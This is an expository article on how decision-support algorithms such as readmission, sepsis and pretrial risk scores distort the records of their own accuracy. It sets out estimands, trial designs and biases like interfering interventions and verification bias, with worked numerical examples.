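# Evaluating decision-support algorithms with observational records or randomised data: the biases of each and how to handle them

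## Why an algorithm's own influence distorts the record of its accuracy

A decision-support algorithm predicts an outcome for a person or recommends an action, and someone else makes the decision. A judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, then decides whether to release or detain them. A hospital doctor sees a sepsis alert and decides whether to start treatment. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use pretrial risk scores, and schools and social services have similar tools.

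The people who run or regulate these tools have good reason to check them, because some work badly. Liu and colleagues cite an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used in hospitals. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

The usual way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happened. This works for rain, which the forecast doesn't affect. It works much less well in intensive care, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, because alerts there are meant to make doctors act. If a doctor's action prevents the predicted event, a correct alert can look like a false alarm.

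Evaluators can use observational records or randomised data. Observational records come from ordinary use, in which people decide freely whom to treat and how much weight to give the algorithm. In randomised data, chance determines either which treatment a person receives (randomised treatment) or whether the decision-maker sees the algorithm's output (randomised display).

### The readmission example

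Hospital readmission illustrates the difficulty. According to *Operational Effectiveness of AI Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare* (2026), US hospitals with excess readmissions within 30 days of discharge have faced payment reductions since October 2012 under an Affordable Care Act programme. Many hospitals now want to predict which patients are likely to return.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The algorithm calculates a patient's risk of an unplanned readmission and shows it to the clinician, who then either schedules a five-day follow-up appointment or discharges the patient with nothing further planned. The appointment counts as the "treatment", even if it involves no drug.

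To turn a risk into a yes-or-no prediction, the hospital picks a threshold and the algorithm flags everyone above it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who return, and negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which patients return. If an algorithm is well calibrated, about half of the patients given a 50% risk will return, and about a fifth of those given a 20% risk.

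These definitions don't account for the fact that follow-up affects whether a patient returns. Statisticians handle this by giving each patient two potential outcomes, Y(0) without follow-up and Y(1) with it, only one of which occurs. An algorithm's standalone performance is how well its predictions match the potential outcomes under a stated treatment. For example, its untreated PPV is the share of all flagged patients, including those who were followed up, who would return if nobody followed them up.

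Suppose the algorithm flags 400 patients, half of whom are frail. Without follow-up, 70% of the frail patients and 30% of the others would come back. Follow-up halves the risk in both groups. Clinicians trust the algorithm and can also see who is frail, so they follow up 90% of the frail patients and 70% of the others.

| Flagged patients | Number | Would return if none had follow-up | Had follow-up | Of these, returned | Had no follow-up | Of these, returned | All returns on record |
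|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 200 | 140 | 180 | 63 | 20 | 14 | 77 |
| Not frail | 200 | 60 | 140 | 21 | 60 | 18 | 39 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 320 | 84 | 80 | 32 | 116 |

Without follow-up, 200 of the 400 would have returned, so the untreated PPV is 50%. The follow-up appointments prevented 84 of those readmissions, and each appears in the record as a false alarm. The record therefore contains 116 returns, which gives a PPV of 29%. A hospital that had measured a PPV of 50% before switching the algorithm on would conclude that it had become much less accurate, even though its predictions are as good as before.

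A much weaker algorithm would also produce the figure of 29% if its flagged patients had an untreated risk of only 29% and clinicians ignored its alerts. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the overall count.

The gap also widens as care improves. If follow-up prevented every readmission instead of half, only the 32 patients readmitted without a follow-up appointment would appear in the record, and the recorded PPV would fall to 8%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same pattern when they simulated extra interventions on top of a published model that runs on hospital records. They varied how often clinicians responded to an alert and how often the response worked. As both rates rose towards 100%, the standard measures of how well the model ranked patients dropped significantly, though the model had not changed.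 In another simulation, where alerts raised the probability of intervention by 0.16, the observed PPV was off by about 65% of its true value. They worry that hospitals will "fix" or discard tools that work.

Updating the algorithm on the new records can harm patients. The updated version would learn that frail patients return 38.5% of the time (77 of 200) and would lower their scores. Clinicians who trusted those scores would then follow up fewer of the patients with most to gain. A similar mistake nearly happened with pneumonia, although ordinary care, rather than an algorithm, had shaped those records. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model built to identify patients who could safely be treated at home rated people with asthma as low-risk. They had done well because hospitals had often given them effective intensive care, which they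 would have lost if sent home.

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it forecasts, which makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a form of life support, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After a few years of such exclusions, a retrained model predicts 0% survival for similar patients. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) call such predictions self-fulfilling. Their standard example of the opposite, a self-negating prediction that helps prevent the outcome it forecasts, is hospital readmission. The same effect occurs outside medicine. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of some US school districts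 that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and spend money on helping them. Every student who graduates because of that help then appears in the record as a prediction error.

Two analyses reach different results for NPV, but both can hold because they compare the recorded value with NPV under different care. Feng and colleagues compare it with NPV under a fixed treatment. They expect the recorded value to be too high, because the patients whom clinicians leave untreated tend to be at lower risk. Ansari and colleagues compare it with NPV under the usual care patients would receive without the algorithm, and derive that it does not change. They assume that the algorithm changes care only through its alerts, so patients without an alert still receive usual care.

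### The causal graph

Feng and colleagues draw the readmission case as a graph in which an arrow means "influences". Patient variables, such as age and frailty, have arrows to the algorithm's prediction, the treatment decision and the outcome. The prediction has an arrow to treatment, as do factors unrelated to the patient, such as how well the algorithm has performed lately. Treatment has an arrow to the outcome. The prediction has no direct arrow to the outcome, because it affects the outcome only through what the clinician does.

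An algorithm can distort the record of its own accuracy by prompting treatments that change the outcomes used to judge it. Feng and colleagues call these treatments interfering medical interventions. Ansari and colleagues use an older name, confounding medical interventions. Feng and colleagues changed it because a confounder, strictly, influences both treatment and outcome, and in their causal graph the prediction influences the outcome only through treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates confounding with lung cancer. Age affects both survival and whether a patient gets surgery or radiotherapy, so it is a confounder. In the paper's hypothetical study, a certain genetic variant also affects survival, but it is not a confounder because the doctors did not know about it when they chose the treatment.

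In the readmission example, analysing only the 80 flagged patients who had no follow-up avoids the effect of follow-up on outcomes but leaves confounding by frailty. Of these 80 patients, 32 (40%) returned. This is closer to the true rate than 29% but still 10 points too low, because clinicians had followed up most of the frail patients and the remaining patients were less frail.

van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that includes blood pressure medication among its predictors. It gives one woman on medication a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if the entry is changed to "no medication". These predictions could be misread as a reason for her to stop her tablets. The difference more likely arises because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised the patients' risk.

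Whether an analyst can correct records of this kind depends partly on propensity and exchangeability. The propensity is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives a treatment, here 90% for frail patients and 70% for the rest. Exchangeability is the assumption that, given the recorded variables, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In the example, it means that the untreated risk was 70% for frail patients and 30% for the others, whether or not they had an appointment. The assumption would fail if clinicians reserved appointments for frail patients who lived alone, living alone raised the risk, and nobody recorded who lived alone. An analyst cannot detect such a failure from the records, because checking would require the untreated outcomes of patients who were treated.

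Positivity requires that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. If clinicians had followed up all 200 frail patients, the records would contain no untreated frail patients, and no amount of further data from the same hospital would show what happens to them without treatment. Feng and colleagues note that violations of positivity become more likely as the algorithm becomes more accurate. Where both conditions hold, weighting the 80 untreated patients by their propensities corrects the 40% to 50%.

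### What randomisation would do

If a coin toss decides whether each of the 400 flagged patients gets an appointment, about 100 frail and 100 sturdier patients go without. Of these, 70 frail and 30 sturdier patients return, so the untreated PPV is 100 out of 200, or 50%, with no adjustment. The coin toss removes every arrow into treatment, whether from the prediction or from anything the clinician noticed, and nobody has to list what the clinician noticed. This is why van Amsterdam and colleagues call randomised trials ideal for predicting outcomes under a chosen treatment, and why van Geloven and colleagues regard them as the only data from which ordinary prediction methods can produce such forecasts.

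However, assigning appointments by coin toss would lead to about 150 readmissions across all 400 patients, compared with 116 under the clinicians' own choices, because it withholds appointments from frail patients who would otherwise have had them. Van Geloven and colleagues add that trials tend to be small and to admit only a narrow range of patients, so an unbiased estimate may be based on too few patients, or on patients unlike those the algorithm is meant for.

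### Where the concern came from

Statisticians first worked out a version of the problem for diagnostic tests. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described verification bias, which arises when a test's own result determines who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a cut-off, so there is little information about cancer in men below it. A missing biopsy hides the disease without changing it, whereas a follow-up appointment changes what happens to the patient. The mathematics is similar, though, because the outcome a treated patient would have had without treatment is also missing data.

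Medical writers had noticed the stronger form of this problem by 1987, in a remark that van Geloven and colleagues quote: "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". People who build predictive models took much longer to recognise it. In 2019 Lenert and colleagues warned that such models would become victims of their own success. *Explicit causal reasoning is needed* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues) replied that adding past interventions to the model as another variable would not solve the problem. It argued that a model that alerts clinicians to high risk should first predict the patient's risk if nobody intervenes.

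A year later, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this effect a general name in *Performative Prediction*, calling a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), the word goes back to Austin, who in 1962 applied it to utterances meant to prompt action. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they judge the model by its performative risk, which is its average error on D(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model one deploys.

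Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace economists' worry about this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. In the example of the 400 patients, a forecast that half will return leads to 29% returning. If a forecast of 10% persuaded clinicians to drop the appointments altogether, 50% would return. If the share returning changes without sudden jumps as the forecast moves from 10% to 50%, some forecast in between will equal the share who return after clinicians have read it.

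That forecast would look perfectly accurate when checked against the hospital's records, but it would understate the 50% risk that Sperrin and colleagues want the clinician to see.

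## Choosing what to measure before choosing the data

That forecast would correctly predict what happens after clinicians read it, but not what happens if nobody acts. Whether it counts as accurate depends on which of the two an evaluator wants to know, and more data won't settle that. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review, finds that existing frameworks leave open which causal estimands (the exact quantities to be estimated) an evaluation of a clinical tool should target. Three estimands are worth distinguishing because they need different data.

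### Three estimands in the readmission example

In a second version of the example with 400 flagged patients, clinicians already arranged follow-up for 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others before the algorithm arrived. At those rates, 152 of the 400 return. Once clinicians see the scores, they follow up 90% of the frail patients and 70% of the others, as in the earlier example, and 116 return. We assume that patients without a flag never get an appointment.

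For standalone performance, Feng and colleagues write the PPV as P(Y(a) = 1 given ŷ = 1), the probability of readmission under treatment a among patients for whom the algorithm predicts it. Here the PPV is 50% with no follow-up (a = 0) and 38% (152 of 400) under usual care without the algorithm, the comparison that Ansari and colleagues use. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that tests the model on its own records before switching it on will measure 38%.

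The effect of display is the difference that showing the score makes. D(1) is the decision a clinician makes after seeing the score, and D(0) is the decision the same clinician would make without it. The effect on outcomes is E[Y(D(1))] − E[Y(D(0))], where E is the average over patients. In the example, display raises the number of appointments from 160 to 320 and prevents 36 readmissions.

A hospital might also ask what would happen if clinicians followed the algorithm every time. If R is the treatment it recommends, the answer is E[Y(R)]. Booking all 400 flagged patients would lead to 100 readmissions if the clinic handled 400 appointments as well as it handled 320, but it might not. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial, because its limited staff responded more slowly as the number of patients grew.

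| Estimand | Formula | In the example | What to randomise | What observational records need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone performance under treatment a | P(Y(a) = 1 given ŷ = 1) | 50% with no follow-up | Treatment | Exchangeability, and positivity for treatment a |
| Effect of display | E[Y(D(1))] − E[Y(D(0))] | 36 fewer readmissions | Display | Comparable cases with and without the output, given the recorded variables |
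| Outcome of following every recommendation | E[Y(R)] | 100 readmissions | Treatment (randomised display gives only bounds) | Exchangeability, and positivity for whichever treatment the algorithm recommends |

### What each design can show

Randomising treatment, as in the earlier coin toss, makes it possible to estimate the standalone PPV. The calculation has to leave out the 200 patients who get an appointment, because including them would give 37.5%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that combining the two arms can rank two models in the wrong order. A model that gives high scores to patients whom treatment doesn't help looks better than it should on the combined data, because those patients have the outcome in both arms.

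The same trial shows what would happen if clinicians followed the algorithm, which recommends an appointment for every flagged patient. Of the 200 flagged patients who got one by chance, 50 returned, which scales up to 100 of all 400. But a coin decided who got an appointment, so the trial can't show whether clinicians would act on the score. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot study that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool suggesting programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, and better predictions would not have changed that.

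Randomising display has the opposite gap. Suppose the hospital takes two groups of 400 flagged patients and shows clinicians the score in only one. It will see 116 readmissions in that group and 152 in the group with hidden scores, but not the 200 that would occur in either group without follow-up. Among the 240 hidden-score patients who got no appointment, 104 (43%) return, which is below the 50% for the whole group without follow-up because clinicians had already picked out many of the frail. Nobody knows how many of the other 160 would have returned without follow-up, so the untreated PPV could be anywhere from 26%, if none would have, to 66%, if all would have.

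This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision-maker's choice determines whose outcomes are observed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a display trial can still be used to measure whether decisions improved. The method was developed for a trial of pretrial risk scores but also applies to readmission. A decision is wrong if it withholds follow-up from a patient who would be readmitted without it, or gives follow-up to a patient who would have stayed out of hospital anyway.

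The evaluator can count the missed patients directly. There were 104 with the score hidden and 32 with it shown, or 72 fewer. The evaluator can't count the needless appointments in either group, but randomisation gives both groups about the same number of patients who would stay out of hospital untreated. Of these, 136 went without an appointment when the score was hidden and 48 did when it was shown, so the shown group had about 88 more needless appointments.

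If a needless appointment counts as much as a missed patient, the score made decisions slightly worse, adding 88 errors and avoiding 72, even though it prevented 36 readmissions. It made decisions better if a needless appointment counts for less than about four-fifths of a missed patient. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method judges decisions only by the untreated outcome, so all 72 newly caught patients count as successes, though half of them are readmitted despite the appointment. The method also assumes that displaying the score affects patients only through the clinician's decision. This assumption fails if a clinician tells a patient the score and the patient reacts to it.

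A display trial gives only a range for the outcome of following every recommendation. In the shown group, 84 of the 320 patients with an appointment returned. If the remaining 80 had also had one, none, some or all of them might have returned, so between 84 and 164 of the 400 would have returned in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive similar bounds for the difference in errors between an algorithm acting alone and a human decision-maker. These apply to any rule whose recommendations the evaluator can compute, including one that nobody displayed during the trial.

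Without randomisation, each estimand depends on assumptions about how people made their decisions. Some hospitals' policies violate positivity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule that offers help to every patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a readmission score. That leaves no untreated patients above 10 to weight. Similarly, a hospital that shows every score has no cases without a displayed score for estimating the effect of display. Comparing patients with different scores doesn't solve this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a score is often a fixed function of the recorded variables, so patients with the same variables get the same score.

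### Models that leave the treatment unstated

An evaluator can compare a prediction with the right potential outcome only if the model's developers have stated which treatment the prediction assumes, and many have not. Van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways of handling past treatment when building a model, and each leaves it unclear which risk the model predicts.

Some developers include treatment as a predictor. The New Zealand cardiovascular model does, so it can give a woman one risk with blood pressure tablets and a lower one without. van Geloven and colleagues explain that the difference between the two risks can be read as the effect of taking or stopping the treatment only if the other predictors account for all the confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the way people were selected into the data did not itself create an association. A model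 fitted to the records of more than 17 million UK adults broke the second condition. It suggested that smokers had a lower risk of dying from COVID-19, probably in part because it also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. As a result, policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of shielding measures.

Other developers use only the patients who received the treatment, or only those who didn't, but this doesn't remove the confounding. If the New Zealand team had used only people who were not taking the tablets, the model would again give the woman the lower risk, based on people who were probably healthier than she is. A review of 58 studies that predict outcomes on ECMO found that all of them used only patients who received it, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it. The data therefore excluded patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable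 for ECMO, about whom the decision is hardest.

Developers can also ignore treatment and predict risk under whatever care patients received. QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk this way. A person may have a low score because similar people started statins during those ten years, so the score doesn't show that the person can safely go without them.

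In the readmission example, a model trained on records from before the algorithm was introduced would predict that 49% of frail flagged patients return, because 60% of them had follow-up. That figure is accurate for usual care but 21 points below their risk without follow-up. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state the treatment along with the population, the moment of use, the outcome and the time horizon. For this model, that could be "the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge if the patient has no follow-up appointment".

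### How an accurate model can harm patients

Good predictions of the wrong risk can lead to bad decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warned in *From algorithms to action* that high accuracy in a prospective validation study does not imply value for treatment decisions. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) similarly finds that when organisations use a model to decide whom to contact, choosing the model on accuracy measures alone does not maximise the benefit of the outreach.

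Such comparisons usually measure accuracy with the AUC, which reflects discrimination, or how well a model separates people who will have the outcome from people who won't. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Some guidance recommends tracking it after deployment to check that the model still works. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that the AUC can stay the same or rise while the model harms patients.

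In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth. It then reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 50 survive with it and 30 without. When the hospital treated everyone, 120 of the 200 survived, and the model's AUC on those records was 0.60. Under the new rule, the hospital treats only the slow-growing group. Survivors fall to 100, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing group, 120 patients would have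 survived with the same number of treatments.

The proof covers a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the new rule treats only those whose prediction exceeds a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so a rising AUC means that this group has moved further from the other. What that implies depends on who lost or gained treatment:

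- If the hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from patients with poor prospects, a rising AUC means that those patients are doing worse.
- If it used to treat no one and now treats patients with good prospects, a rising AUC means that they are doing better.
- If it used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, as in the readmission example, a falling AUC is the good sign, because treatment has brought their risk closer to everyone else's.

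None of these results depends on the model's accuracy on the old records. In numerical experiments, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But the model would also have looked miscalibrated if the new rule had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, the treatment hasn't changed or has no effect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This applies to calibration against recorded outcomes, whereas a model that predicts the untreated risk can remain perfectly calibrated against Y(0)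 while clinicians use it to prevent half of the readmissions.

They recommend measuring the effect on patients directly, ideally in a trial that gives a random selection of caregivers access to the model.

### Why standalone accuracy still matters

A hospital can't work out what to repair from the effect on patients alone. Ansari and colleagues point out that if a display trial finds no improvement, the model may be fine but clinicians may not trust it, or the condition it predicts may have no effective treatment. Without a trial, even an improvement is hard to attribute to the model, because the season or other changes in practice might explain it.

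Suppose two hospitals each run a display trial and find no effect. In the first, the untreated PPV is 50%, but clinicians rarely open the alert. In the second, clinicians act on every alert, but the flagged patients are no more likely to return than anyone else. The first hospital needs to change how it presents the alert or train its staff, rather than retrain the model. The second needs a new model. Because both trials gave the same result, the hospitals need the untreated PPV to tell which problem they have.

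The effect of displaying the score also varies by time and place, because it depends on what clinicians would have done without the score, how many appointments are available and how well follow-up works. If the hospital introduces a better follow-up programme, it will need a new trial to learn how much the score now helps, but the untreated PPV of 50% will still hold as long as the patients haven't changed.

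## Listing the biases in observational records

A trial that assigned follow-up at random would give the hospital its untreated PPV directly. The appointments that the score prompts are one of several ways in which ordinary records differ from such a trial. Epidemiologists use a procedure called target trial emulation to find the others. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise researchers to write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it with the records they have. The protocol states who is eligible, which treatments the trial compares, how it assigns them, how long it follows people, which outcome it counts, which effect it estimates and how it analyses the data.

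Writing the protocol can expose serious mistakes. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared women already taking hormone therapy with women who were not. It suggested that the therapy protected against coronary heart disease, but a later trial found that starting it raised the risk. Other researchers then used the same records to compare women who were just starting therapy with women who did not start, and found an increase similar to the trial's. The first study had probably missed many of the women harmed early in therapy, because they were no longer users when the study began.

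A trial can't lose these early cases, because everyone's follow-up starts at assignment. Epidemiologists call this starting point time zero. In a survey of 200 observational drug studies that Hansford and colleagues cite, over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misplacing time zero. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives 70% for the same survey and describes a 21-item checklist for reporting trial emulations.

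Target trial emulation prevents mistakes in study design, but it doesn't remove confounding or correct bad measurements. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do, since records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The protocol still helps someone evaluating an algorithm find biases, including those that nobody can fix.

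### The protocol line by line

*Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), the first version of their readmission paper, applies the procedure to an imaginary algorithm that predicts each patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, with and without anti-nausea medicine. The clinician then decides whether to give the medicine. Because the condition isn't life-threatening, Feng and colleagues think hospitals might agree to assign the medicine at random instead. The table compares that ideal study with ordinary records.

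| Part of the protocol | Ideal study | Ordinary records | Bias behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All surgical patients | Patients for whom someone ran the algorithm | Selective querying (spectrum or referral bias) |
| Time of query | Before the operation | Whenever the clinician chooses | Off-label or mistimed use |
| Treatment | Chance decides who gets the medicine | Clinicians decide, partly because of the score | Interfering interventions |
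| Outcome | An expert panel decides who had nausea or vomiting | A computer program infers it from the health record | Differential measurement error; circular definitions |

Feng and colleagues list interfering interventions under outcome, because treatment changes the outcome. This list has a separate line for treatment, as Hernán and Robins's protocol does.

They expect this layout to ensure that no source of bias goes unnoticed, but it can only reveal differences on the lines someone thought to include. Their later list, for the readmission algorithm, includes two biases missing from the nausea table. Patients may join or leave a hospital because of the algorithm, and insurers may pay according to predicted risk. Neither the table nor the list has a line for outcomes missing from the records. In the readmission example, the ideal study would contact every patient after 30 days, but the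 hospital's records may show only returns to that hospital.

The protocol should also record whether the score reached the person deciding. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the recommendation entered the decision, which treatment the clinician intended and which treatment the patient received. Routine records often show only the treatment received. A risk score stored in a database may have arrived after the clinician decided, or nobody may have read it.

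Treatment that matches the recommendation doesn't prove that the clinician followed it. In the readmission example, 320 of the 400 flagged patients have an appointment, which looks like 80% adherence, but clinicians booked 160 such appointments before they had the algorithm. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a flagged patient without follow-up may be someone the clinician chose not to book or someone who turned the appointment down.

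Yang and colleagues sort observational records into three kinds. The first comes from hospitals that have not introduced the model. An evaluator can calculate what the model would have predicted for past patients, and it cannot have influenced their care, though ordinary treatment still affected their outcomes. The second comes from hospitals that use the model and log each use, so the evaluator can separate decisions that drew on the score from those that did not. The third comes from hospitals that use the model without a log, so the evaluator cannot separate these decisions.

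### The biases and their signs

The next table gives the usual effect of each bias on measured accuracy and a sign that an evaluator can look for. The effects listed for treatment are relative to accuracy if nobody were treated, and they apply when treatment helps patients.

| Bias | Usual effect on the record | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering interventions | PPV too low, NPV too high | Treatment becomes more common just above the alert threshold, or after the launch |
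| Selective querying | Too low if clinicians query hard cases, too high if they query cases that suit the algorithm | Queried patients differ from the rest in age, severity or outcome rate |
| Off-label or mistimed use | Too high if queries come late, often too low if they come early | Predictions dated after the first test or treatment; queries for outpatients |
| Missing outcomes | Sensitivity too high and specificity too low, if staff mainly check positives | Flagged patients are more likely to have a confirmed outcome, positive or negative |
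| Differential measurement error | Either direction | A manual review finds more recording errors in one group than in another |
| Circular outcome definitions | Too high | The outcome becomes more common once staff can see the score |
| Patients moving between hospitals | Either direction | Flagged patients drop out of the records more often than others; the mix of patients changes after the launch |
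| Payment rules tied to predicted risk | As for interfering interventions, if insurers pay for more care at high risk | Patients with the same score get different care under different insurers |

Selective querying can greatly change a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital encounters. The hospitals ran it on every adult, so clinicians did not choose which patients it scored. Its AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 for patients whom the emergency department sent home and 0.75 for those it admitted. Sepsis is easier to distinguish from a minor complaint than from another serious illness. If clinicians had queried the model only for patients they were about to admit, the AUC calculated from the records would have been about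 0.75.

Differential measurement error arises when the method of recording outcomes makes more mistakes for some patients than for others. Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who look harder for breast cancer in women they know take hormone therapy. The records would show more cancer among users even if the therapy had no effect. Using deaths from an independent registry avoids this problem, because the doctor's attention doesn't change which deaths the registry records. In the nausea example, the computer program might miss more cases on wards where nurses write shorter notes. If those wards also treat most of the high-risk patients, many correct predictions would look like false alarms.

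An outcome's definition is circular when the prediction helps to decide the outcome. Staff may be more likely to record nausea if the algorithm predicted it, and emergency doctors may readmit someone partly because an old score rated them high-risk. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, call this incorporation bias and say it can make a test look more accurate than it is. An expert panel that decides the outcome avoids this bias only if its members don't know the test result. The bias can also arise when the definition includes one of the model's inputs but not its score. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, warns of this where a molecular test is both an input to the model and part of the definition of a benign nodule.

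Including treatment in the outcome can also make an evaluation circular. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 papers on Covid-19 models. Of these, 21 recommended their model for treatment decisions but had not analysed treatment in a way that suited this use, and four of the 21 counted treatment as part of the outcome. The review also used Dutch hospital records to estimate the 28-day risk for a 75-year-old man with two medical conditions. His risk of dying without entering intensive care was 33%, but his risk of either dying or entering intensive care was 46%. If doctors used a score for the combined outcome to choose whom to admit to intensive care, every admission it prompted would count as a correct prediction.

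Patients who change hospitals affect both who is in the records and which outcomes appear there. If a fifth of the 116 flagged patients who return to hospital go to a different one, the recorded PPV falls from 29% to 23%. Hernán and Robins warn against excluding people who disappear from a database, for example after changing insurers. The analysis should treat them as lost to follow-up, because those who leave may differ from those who stay.

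Payment rules tied to a risk score affect outcomes by changing treatment, even when the clinician doesn't trust or read the score. If an insurer covers follow-up only for patients above a certain predicted risk, those just below the cut-off may not get it. A strict rule can also violate positivity, as the rule based on the LACE index does.

### Verification bias in numbers

A small example shows how far missing outcomes can distort a result. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it detects 80 of the 100, and a specificity of 90%, so it gives a negative result to 810 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then definitively examine everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative.

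| Test result | Diseased | Healthy | Diseased and verified | Healthy and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 82 | 171 |

An evaluator who uses only verified people gets a sensitivity of 80/82 (98%) and a specificity of 81/171 (47%). The test then appears to catch almost every case but raise false alarms for about half of healthy people, when its main weakness is that it misses a fifth of cases. The predictive values are still correct because they are calculated separately for people who test positive and people who test negative. The PPV is 80/170 (47%) and the NPV is 98% in both the full and the verified data.

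Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that in effect counts each verified negative as ten people. The 2 missed cases become 20 and the 81 healthy people become 810, which restores the sensitivity of 80% and the specificity of 90%. The method assumes that, among people with the same test result, verification is unrelated to disease. If doctors instead examined the negatives who had symptoms and found 8 diseased people among the 83, the tenfold weighting would imply 80 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%. The method also requires positivity, which here means that people with each test result must have some chance of being verified.

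Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity depends on very few people. If the random 10% included 1 missed case instead of 2, it would be 89%, and with 3 it would be 73%. About one time in eight, the sample would include none, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation with 5,000 people, 10% of them verified, and a true AUC of 0.75. The corrected AUC was right on average, but 95% of the simulated studies gave values between 0.58 and 0.86. A fully verified study of only 100 people would have been about as precise.

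Verification bias is common in studies of real tests. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied the Begg and Greenes correction to a needle test for breast cancer, and the test's estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%. Specificity barely changed, because the test gave almost no false positives. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies and identified verification bias as their main limitation. Only seven of them checked women with a negative screen against a cancer registry to find cancers the screen had missed.

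In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, an AI system identified all 48 cancers that surgery confirmed. But surgeons had removed only 73 of the 1,009 nodules, so the 100% sensitivity applies only to those 73. Doctors had mostly judged the others from cell samples, which can miss a cancer. Checking some patients by a different method causes a bias that Stahlmann and colleagues call differential verification bias, which can raise or lower the measured accuracy.

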